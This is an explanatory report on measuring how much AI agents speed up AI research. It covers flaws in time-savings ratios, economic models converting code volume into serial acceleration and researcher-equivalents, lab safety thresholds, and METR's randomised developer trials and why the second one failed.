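# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research when agents do the work themselves

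## Why time saved stops working as a measure

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces new AI models. The work repeats a cycle in which somebody thinks of an improvement, designs and codes an experiment, runs it on specialised chips, and uses the results to decide what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and includes research on the safety and security of models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term only for work that improves what AI systems can do.

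Language models now do a growing share of AI research, mostly as agents. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, write and run code, read the error messages and try again until it reaches a goal that a person or another agent has set. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, use their own agents to build their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that suggested snippets of code to agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

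OpenAI and Anthropic need to know how much AI speeds up AI R&D because they have tied safety commitments to the answer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI capabilities advance at double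 their earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that it already has. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Chan and colleagues mention that governments could use a measure of the speedup to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for developers, including OpenAI, to be required to track their progress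 in public.

None of these thresholds counts hours saved. Time saved is simply what researchers could most easily measure while people still did the work.

### Assisted and autonomous work

A researcher with a small question might suspect that removing near-duplicate documents from the training data would improve a model. To test this, somebody has to write the filter, train one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, compare the two on fresh text, and write up the answer. Suppose that doing this by hand takes eight hours of a skilled person's attention, not counting the time the chips run unattended.

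The researcher asks an agent for the filter, reads it, notices that it throws out documents that merely quote each other, and has the agent fix it. They then ask for the training script, which they also read and adjust, followed by the comparison and a chart, and draw their own conclusion. This is assisted work, meaning a person does it with AI help and stays involved throughout. Suppose it takes four hours.

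Alternatively, the researcher writes a paragraph asking an agent to test whether removing near-duplicates helps, using a given dataset and staying within a compute limit, and to report back. The agent chooses a definition of "near-duplicate", writes and debugs the code, trains both models and returns a page of findings. This is autonomous work, which an agent carries from a goal to a result with little or no human involvement. The person spends ten minutes on it. That time can shrink further, since another agent reading last night's results might raise the question of duplicates and assign the work unprompted.

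Real work is often partly assisted and partly autonomous. OpenAI found that in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, a person corrected the agent, redirected it or took over from it at least once. A task can also start as autonomous work and become assisted partway through. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a person's hours reflect how much work gets done only while the person is doing some of it.

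### The time savings factor

The usual measure for assisted work is a ratio:

*time savings factor = estimated human time for the task without AI ÷ human time actually spent on it with AI*

It goes back to Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with its model Claude and had Claude estimate two things for each: how long a competent professional would have needed unaided, and how long the user had in fact spent. The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and Claude put the saving at about 80 per cent. (On a single task, a saving of 80 per cent is a factor of 5.)

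The top half of the ratio is the time the task would have taken without AI. Someone has to estimate it, because the person who did the task with AI did not also do it without. People estimate task times only moderately well. On a set of software tasks with recorded completion times, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.67 between developers' own forecasts and the actual times, both on a logarithmic scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only each task's title and description, reached 0.46.

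METR applied the method to agents, using 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An LLM judge (a language model that assesses other work) estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. METR measured the time actually spent by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. The judge's estimates typically differed from human estimates by a factor of two to three, and there were only 34 human estimates to compare against. That is enough to distinguish a factor of 10 from a factor of 100, but not differences much smaller than that.

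Applied to the duplicates experiment, the ratio behaves as follows.

| How the task gets done | Human time without AI | Human time with AI | Time savings factor | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an agent's help | 8 h | 4 h | 2 | 4 h |
| After ten minutes of instruction | 8 h | 10 min | 48 | 7 h 50 min |
| With nobody involved | 8 h | 0 | undefined | 8 h |

The output is the same in every row: one page with the same finding on it.

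### Four ways the factor fails

The plainest trouble is the vanishing denominator. Between the first row and the second the factor grows 24-fold while the output does not change at all. If the researcher types the instruction in one minute instead of ten, the factor jumps to 480, for a gain of nine minutes. Once the person's share is small, the ratio mostly registers how briefly the person was there. METR's windows conceal this by putting a floor under the denominator. A single message counts as ten minutes, so on a day with only this task the factor could never exceed 48, and that ceiling comes from the choice of window. With no person involved, even the record gets murky, because a transcript may show one agent's instruction to another exactly as it shows human typing. (METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mix-ups.)

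Subtracting instead of dividing fixes the arithmetic, since hours saved level off at eight. But the result is then just an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and it leaves out the computing that replaced the person. Sometimes there is no basis for that estimate. Anthropic describes agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, and closed 97 per cent of the gap between a floor and a ceiling of performance. People still chose the problem and the scoring rule. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, but nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 97 per cent, so the top of the ratio should be left blank.

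Concurrency, meaning one person running several agents at the same time, also makes the time saved on each task ambiguous. People seldom watch an agent work; they usually start another task. If a researcher spends an hour moving among three agents, each of which finishes a task that would have taken eight hours without AI, there are two ways to calculate the speedup. Timing each task from start to finish gives one hour per task, a factor of 8. Dividing the hour equally among the tasks gives twenty minutes each, a factor of 24. Both are valid because the researcher spent the hour on all three tasks. METR's transcript study counts a shared window once and computes one factor per person per day, which gives a sensible figure for the day but none for individual tasks.

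Concurrency also causes problems for experiments that time people task by task. METR (2026) found such timings unreliable for open-source developers who ran several agents at once. This was one of several problems that led METR to redesign its experiment. Some participants said they worked on something unrelated while they waited. In the transcript study, the person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while the other six had between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may well raise the factor, but the extra tasks may also be the least important. People are also running more agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent's running time each) for every workday of human labour.

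AI also leads people to do tasks they would not have done if it hadn't made them easier, which is called task substitution. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years, or 8,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If the engineer spent 40 hours on the work (Anthropic gives no figure), the ratio of time without AI to time with it is 200. But Anthropic presents the fixes as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so nobody actually saved four years.

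If a researcher would not spend eight hours on a tool, it is worth less than eight hours to them. If they would have spent up to half an hour on it, and get it with ten minutes of instruction, they gain twenty minutes, but the table would show a saving of seven hours and fifty minutes. METR calls time-consuming, low-value work of this sort "Cadillac tasks", and they are common. It cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27 per cent of Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. In a sample of eight code changes by one METR staff member, such work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated unaided time. Some substituted work is surely valuable, perhaps including the error fixes, but the hours a person would have needed are a poor guide to which work that is.

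Finally, the factor counts a task as done even when nobody has confirmed that the output is right. Assisted work gets at least a weak check because the user is watching. METR's judge relied on that check, counting work as successful if the user approved or moved on to something else, and as worth zero minutes if the user objected. But it also tended to count work as successful when the user had quit without complaint. In autonomous work there is no user to object, so a judge that treats silence as success would count every task as successful.

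On present evidence, judging agents' research by time saved would be a serious mistake. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an experiment in which frontier agents were given research questions, thousands of dollars' worth of model access and computing, and six days. The agents produced two papers, and the original authors, acting as reviewers, rejected both. Among other faults, the agents had dropped promising directions based on low-quality or synthetic data. The time savings factor would still have been very high, because the papers took almost no human time to produce. The researchers spent over a hundred hours going through the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

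Checking also takes human time, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its estimates left out the time users spent validating Claude's work outside the conversation. If the researcher needs three hours to verify the duplicates experiment, counting that time lowers the factor from 48 to about 2.5. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The large factors therefore come mainly from unchecked work, where there is the least reason to trust them.

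### What a replacement has to do

A better measure has to start from output, so that a finding counts the same however little a person contributed to it. It has to weight that output by its value, or agents will look most productive when they build tools nobody needed. It also has to set the output against the computing and human attention used to produce and check it. Finally, it has to relate to the pace of research, which is what the safety thresholds are mostly about.

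The same time savings can imply different gains in research speed, depending on how the parts of research fit together. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, which makes the coding 4 times faster, and four hours in meetings, which the agent doesn't speed up. That day's work would have taken twenty hours unaided, a gain of 2.5 times. But this figure counts the extra code as useful even without more meetings. If research needs equal amounts of coding and meetings, measured in unaided hours, then progress that used to take an eight-hour day now takes one hour of coding and four of meetings, a gain of only 1.6 times.

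In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its policy to make clear that its phrase about doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities, because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity (Anthropic 2026). The policy now defines the doubled rate as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power (from more chips and better algorithms together), a doubled year would bring a gain of about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that gain.

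Several measures might meet these demands. Researcher-equivalents are the number of additional human researchers who would add as much research output as the agents do. Useful agent-hours count only the running time of agents whose output was correct and used. Output per oversight hour is the agents' output divided by the hours people spent specifying, steering, checking and correcting their work. Cost comparisons estimate what the same result would have cost from human researchers. One form is the expenditure horizon of METR (2026), the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement.

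The remaining candidate measures the pace of model improvement rather than the agents' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that pace from inside the company. METR describes this as a lagging measure, because a gain shows up only once a model has it. Anyone using it must also separate the agents' contribution from those of human researchers and growing computing power. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

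## Economic theory: turning agent work into researcher-equivalents

Researcher-equivalents measure agents' work by the number of extra researchers a company would have to hire to get the same amount of research. If a company with 100 researchers would need 300 more to match what its agents add, the agents are worth 300 researcher-equivalents, regardless of how much time people spent instructing them. A company can't observe the same year both with agents and with extra hires instead, so the number has to be estimated using an economic model of what extra researchers would add.

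### Faster people and more people

Ryan Greenblatt defines the main quantities in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a response to Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos Preview. Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which everybody at a company would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. At a factor of 4, they would do four hours of coding, thinking, writing and meetings in every hour. Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company's staff would have to grow to match the same output, if the new employees had the same spread of skills and knowledge as the existing ones. Researcher-equivalents are the extra staff this implies, so a company of 100 with a parallel factor of 4 has 300 of them. OpenAI's "High" threshold, which is defined as equivalent to giving every researcher one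 capable assistant, is roughly a parallel acceleration of 2.

A parallel acceleration is worth much less than a serial one of the same size. Suppose a company that wants better training data grows from one researcher to a hundred. They all read the same results, so several of them think of removing near-duplicates in the same week, and the company pays for the same finding several times. A hundred people must also wait as long as one for test models to finish training before they can plan a follow-up. And they share the same chips, so each gets a hundredth of the computing power that the lone researcher had. One researcher working a hundred times faster would run short of chips too, but wouldn't repeat their own experiments and could read each result before choosing the next experiment.

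A simple way to express the loss is an exponent, λ, between 0 and 1:

*serial acceleration = (parallel acceleration)^λ*

If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many people do as much as the original staff working ten times faster, while if λ is 0.4, the equivalent speedup is 6.3 times. The value of λ is a matter of judgement, and small differences in it greatly change the result when converting speed to headcount.

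### Which day to average over

Even for one researcher, the overall gain from AI depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half in meetings, both before and after adopting AI, and that AI makes the coding 4 times faster. The gain is 1.6 if measured on the work done in a day before AI, and 2.5 if measured on the work done in a day now.

METR (2026) calls these figures the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks, and argues that the gain in value lies between them. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this for people who divide their time as well as possible, provided that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. With AI, the researcher could finish the old day's work in five hours and spend the other three on more of the same mix, producing 1.6 old days' worth. Whatever they choose to do instead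 must be worth at least that much. Without AI, they would have needed two and a half days to do what they now do in one. They could have worked in today's proportions before AI but chose not to, so two and a half old days were worth at least as much as one of today's.

The answer's position in the range depends on how well more code makes up for less of other work. METR's example uses a convenient assumption, that value equals the square root of the product of coding output and other output. The table applies this assumption to a researcher who spends half the day coding both before and after AI.

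| Speedup on coding | Gain averaged over the old day | Gain in value | Gain averaged over today's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

At a speedup of 4, the two averages are close enough to be useful. At 100, which coding agents that need only a short instruction are heading toward, the true speedup could be anywhere between 2 and 50. The top of that range is especially unreliable because of low-value Cadillac tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for such tasks, the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value without limit. One of them started building personal apps when a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. This cut the work from months to minutes, but he had built almost none before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little to him.

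### Kwa's estimate from the volume of code

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to narrow the range in a July 2026 note. Kwa started from Anthropic's records, which show that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa then asked what serial acceleration this increase implies, assuming for now that a line of new code is as good as a line of old code and that AI speeds up only coding.

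The simplest answer uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If *C* is the amount of code, *R* the amount of all other research work and *β* the share of time that goes to coding, then research output is

*Y = C^β × R^(1 − β)*

With *R* unchanged and code multiplied by *M*, output grows by

*U = M^β*

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. The result is the square root of 8, or 2.83, which means coding agents were worth as much to Anthropic as having its researchers do everything 2.83 times faster.

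Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The answer depends heavily on β, falling to 1.87 if coding took 30 per cent of researchers' time before AI and rising to 4.29 if it took 70 per cent. At exactly a third, the answer is 2, so Kwa's claim that every version of the model gives more than 2 holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time.

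The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes a particular degree of substitutability between code and other work. They might be more like left and right shoes, so that extra code is useless without extra thinking to go with it, or more like butter and margarine. To cover these cases, Kwa moves to a more general formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

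The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, as σ approaches 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas, and higher values mean closer substitutes. The model also separates two things that are easy to run together: the amount of code, *M*, and the speedup per hour of coding, *g*. If coding gets faster, people may spend more or less time on it, so that

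*M = g × (time spent coding now ÷ time spent coding before)*

Kwa assumes that researchers split their time to produce as much research as possible. For each σ, only one value of *g* is then consistent with an eightfold increase in code.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Serial acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
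| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes as σ varies. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers shift away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code must mean that each hour of coding became far more productive, which frees a great deal of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a much smaller hourly speedup explains the same increase. The errors from choosing the wrong σ therefore roughly cancel. If we instead start from an hourly speedup of 8, the same model gives 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2, which is why Kwa prefers to work from the volume of code.

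The cancellation is partly luck. Near σ = 1, a change in σ shifts the logarithm of *U* by approximately

*β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)*

The expression in square brackets is zero when *M* equals *e*², about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be 8. It won't stay there. At a twentyfold increase in code, the model gives 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and 6.0 with σ at 2, so anyone repeating the exercise on later data will have to know σ. (Kwa's simple extrapolation already had code output more than 10 times its old level by the end of June 2026.)

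The eightfold figure also limits what σ can be. If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, and coding took half the day, researchers who stopped spending time on coding could at most double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean an hourly speedup above 23 and less than 17 per cent of time spent on coding. But someone who is confident that research needs code and thinking in nearly fixed proportions should instead conclude that Anthropic's researchers are writing far more code than is useful.

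Kwa's last refinement drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. It separates low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick chart, from high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run, which people have to review more carefully. The speedup on high-stakes code is assumed to be the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes chart scripts 8 times faster to write, it makes training-run code 2 times faster. Kwa treats the two kinds of code as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and still uses a Cobb-Douglas function to combine code as a whole with everything else.

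Much of the eightfold increase then consists of low-stakes lines, and the serial acceleration falls to 2.33 if low-stakes work took up 90 per cent of coding time before AI, or to 2.66 if it took up 30 per cent. Kwa considers shares outside that range implausible and settles on a central estimate of about 2.5. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with work other than code. A speedup of just 1.3 there would raise the basic figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

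### How much of the code is real

The eightfold figure is the weakest part of the estimate, and Kwa names several ways it could mislead. The most obvious is that AI-written code may be longer for the same function. In an early-2025 METR experiment, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Kwa's central figure of 1.83, described in the note as sketchy, would cut the real increase in code to about 4.4-fold and the acceleration to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so verbosity can't explain much of the later growth.

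Some of the new code may do little for research even if it is concise. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a visualiser for the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The CES model partly allows for this, because it gives each extra line less value when code and other work are complements. But it assumes that people stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may keep going, because building things with an agent is fun and company policy may encourage it. People also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In a 2025 METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

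Kwa concludes that these effects would have to be very large to bring the true figure below 2. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, accepts that a factor of 2 is plausible, but objects to revising an estimate so much because of a single metric, and gives more weight to the problems that Kwa lists. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With β still at 0.5, the acceleration is then about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa does about which people Anthropic counts as contributors.

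Rush's discounts are guesses, but so are the assumptions they replace. The 1.6 figure is also close to the 1.55 that Greenblatt had estimated for Anthropic by a different method. Redwood Research published that low-confidence estimate, which drew partly on the views of well-informed employees, in April 2026. Kwa's calculation shows convincingly that substitutability isn't the main uncertainty at this level of code output. It can't show how much of the code was worth having, and Anthropic could learn more about that by examining the code than anyone can by refining the formula.

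### From labour to progress

Researchers who work 2.83 times faster do not make research go 2.83 times faster, because they still have to wait for experiments. Greenblatt approximates the relationship with

*research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*

Here labour is the serial acceleration, and compute is the factor by which computing for experiments has grown. If both double, the pace doubles. If labour grows by Kwa's factor of 2.83 and compute stays fixed, the pace rises by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace through labour alone would require labour to grow by a factor of about 3.5.

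This pace covers only research itself, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall AI progress to companies training systems with more computing power. Doubling the pace of overall progress through research alone therefore requires research to be 2.5 times faster, since two-thirds of 2.5 plus one-third is 2. That takes about 5.3 times as much labour. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers either 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute making up the rest.

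| Exponent on labour | Research pace at 2.83x labour | Labour needed to double the research pace | Labour needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 10x | 21x |

Kwa compares the 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. But that threshold concerns what AI systems can do, so the relevant number is 5.3 on Greenblatt's figures. Redwood Research reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it then observed. Its staff survey had put the observed gain at 4x, so the required gain would be about 40x. Greenblatt thinks 40x labour would far more than double progress, and asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning if it meant serial acceleration.

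The conversion also works in reverse, from a speedup to the labour needed to produce it. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, and Cotra infers that algorithmic improvement must have become 2 to 3 times faster. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the present is around 10x, with wide uncertainty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI alone and stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On Greenblatt's figures, that acceleration corresponds to about 3.7 times as much labour.

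Such calculations attribute to AI whatever the other inputs don't explain, so their results depend on how much computing the researchers had. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased computing in proportion to the help from AI, AI's share of the acceleration drops from METR's estimate of 80 per cent to less than half.

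The same uncertainty applies to the formula itself. A production function like Greenblatt's assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, whereas economists who expect severe bottlenecks think that extra labour soon stops helping. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speedup from added labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though a shortage of computing could still limit progress later. If Tadepalli is right about the extra computing, the speedup didn't come from labour alone and is weaker evidence against those views than Davidson suggests.

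Converting serial acceleration to researcher-equivalents gives a result that depends heavily on λ. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 corresponds to 3.7 times the staff if λ is 0.7, and to 9.9 times if λ is 0.4. For a team of 100, the agents would be worth between 270 and 890 extra people. At Cotra's 10x, the same values of λ imply between 27 and 316 times the staff, and the comparison is no longer meaningful. Cotra pictures each researcher in a "time warp bubble", living ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched the effect by hiring any number of people. This limit doesn't appear in the formula, which gives a headcount for every speed. Serial acceleration is the safer number to report, and a researcher-equivalent figure is close to uninterpretable without its λ.

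### When agents choose and do the work

These estimates of labour all rely on how people use their own time, except the ones that start from measured progress or staff opinion. Kwa can infer what code is worth because a researcher who writes another script gives up something else to do it. If the script takes an hour, the researcher presumably thinks it is worth an hour of reading, planning or talking to colleagues. That inference gets weaker as the script takes less of the researcher's time, and when an agent chooses and completes a task unprompted, nobody has given up anything except some computing.

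Kwa's lower bound on the value of barely useful code shrinks quickly as people spend less time instructing agents. Kwa observes that most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25 on such code, so code that would take a day by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of a day of ordinary coding, or they wouldn't bother. If a ten-minute instruction produces a day's work, the speedup is 48 and the minimum value falls to a forty-eighth of a day. With no instruction, there is no minimum. Similarly, the volume of code used to reflect how researchers divided their day, but an agent running overnight can raise it without anybody deciding that more code was worth having.

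Substitutability barely mattered at an eightfold increase, but it also matters much more once agents do all the coding. Suppose people then spend the whole day on the other half of research, which AI still doesn't speed up. In Kwa's CES model, with β at 0.5, output can at most double if σ is 0, quadruple if σ is 0.5, and grow about tenfold if σ is 0.7. If σ is 1, there is no limit. We can't infer σ from the volume of code, because people no longer divide their time between coding and the rest. And if agents also choose the experiments and interpret the results, there is no longer a split between coding and human work to define β.

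Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of the work that AI does, along with agent oversight and how companies allocate computing. The share of work is worth knowing, but it can't be converted into a measure of acceleration. Greenblatt warns that, depending on how the share is defined, AI doing 90 per cent of the work can be far less useful than making everybody ten times faster.

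How a company allocates its computing may turn out to be more informative, because it again involves a tradeoff. Agents run on chips that could have trained experimental models, so moving chips from experiments to agents gives some indication of what the company thinks another hour of agent work is worth. Managers make that judgement about all their agents at once, and they could be as wrong as the developers who thought AI was making them faster.

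## Experiments and surveys with human researchers

The developers who misjudged their own speed were in a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR randomly assigned when they could use AI, so it could directly compare their work with and without it. That kind of comparison stopped working within a year, and the companies now rely heavily on asking people to estimate the difference.

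### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 issues they wanted to work on anyway, mostly bug reports and feature requests. The issues took two hours on average. The developers forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each issue, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

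Listing the issues before the draw prevented a common error in measuring output. Earlier field experiments found gains of 14 to 51 per cent by counting lines of code, saved changes or submitted pieces of work. But people using AI may write longer code for the same function or split one job into several submissions, which raises the count without getting more done.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

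This result is too old to describe current AI, since the tools are long out of date. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying it to future models or to other kinds of work. The developers they studied had spent an average of five years on their projects, which had very high standards for code.

The developers' misjudgement matters more today than the slowdown. METR based the 19 per cent figure on the hours developers recorded for each issue, so it trusted them to know how long a task had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which is what a survey about speedup requires people to estimate.

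### Why the second trial failed

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that the data had become an unreliable measure of AI's effect. The raw estimates are below. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
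|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably saving these developers more time than the raw figures suggest, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

A growing share of developers refused to take part because the study design required them to do about half of their work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected the most from AI.

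Of the developers who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI. If the developer withholds the first task, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial shows no effect.

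METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. For the 20-hour task, the 18 extra hours working by hand would have earned a developer $2,700 at the old rate but $900 at the new one. METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed to the problem, but that the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. This undermines the randomisation, because the tasks people still finish without AI are likely to be the ones that are quick to do that way. Working without AI therefore looks faster than it is.

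*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated how much the missing tasks and developers could have affected the measured time saving. The saving was 6 per cent across the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained the most. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, TFD estimated a saving of about 20 per cent. TFD stresses that this can't correct for observations nobody has. The estimate still helps show how much the result depends on those observations, because a task that goes from 20 hours to two is a saving of 90 per cent, far above any saving used in the calculation.

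Working on several tasks at once would have been a problem even if nobody had dropped out. If a developer waiting for an agent worked on a task from the group without AI, the two groups interfered with each other. The developer kept interrupting the manual task to check on the agent, and could count the same hour towards either task or both. METR judged this less severe than the missing people and tasks, but higher pay can't fix it, and it gets worse as people run more agents.

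METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer data as evidence of "material acceleration". That judgement is reasonable, but the estimates alone would not support it. It is based mainly on what participants said and on reasoning about who and what was missing from the data.

### Trials that could still work

METR has considered several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might bring back people who refuse to work without AI, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks. Neither would make it easier to measure the time spent on a task when agents run concurrently. METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR would then only need to measure each person's total output, not the time spent on each task, but half the participants would have to give up AI completely.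 The results would also be much less precise, because METR would be randomising 57 developers instead of 800 tasks. METR (2026) had also begun to estimate time savings from its staff's transcripts, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI but provides no comparison group.

Once agents do most of the work, it makes more sense to randomise whole projects. Suppose a company plans forty attempts to improve its training data. Half the teams use agents as they like, and the others use none, or only last year's. The company records how long each project takes to reach a target set in advance. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how much agents speed up a whole project, including the work they do overnight and the delays they don't shorten. Each team needs a fixed share of the company's chips, because the teams with agents could otherwise take more and slow down the others.

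Such a trial can detect only large effects. If the length of similar projects typically varies by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the company needs about 16 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of speed at the 5 per cent significance level. To detect a 20 per cent gain, it needs about 230 in each group. Project trials would therefore have been impractical for the small effects that METR was looking for in 2025, but they suit the severalfold gains that companies now report.

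A smaller change to METR's design would let developers work on several issues at once. A developer would submit a batch of ten issues, one random draw would decide whether they can use AI on the whole batch, and METR would record the total time to finish it. The researcher who spent an hour moving among three agents would then have a single speedup of 24, and nobody would have to decide how much of the hour belongs to each task.

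The batch design estimates how fast one person with agents can complete a given list of tasks. Because the developer writes the list in advance, it can't fill up with low-value tasks that AI makes easy, but it also leaves out any valuable work that agents think of themselves. Somebody still has to do ten issues by hand, so people may refuse.

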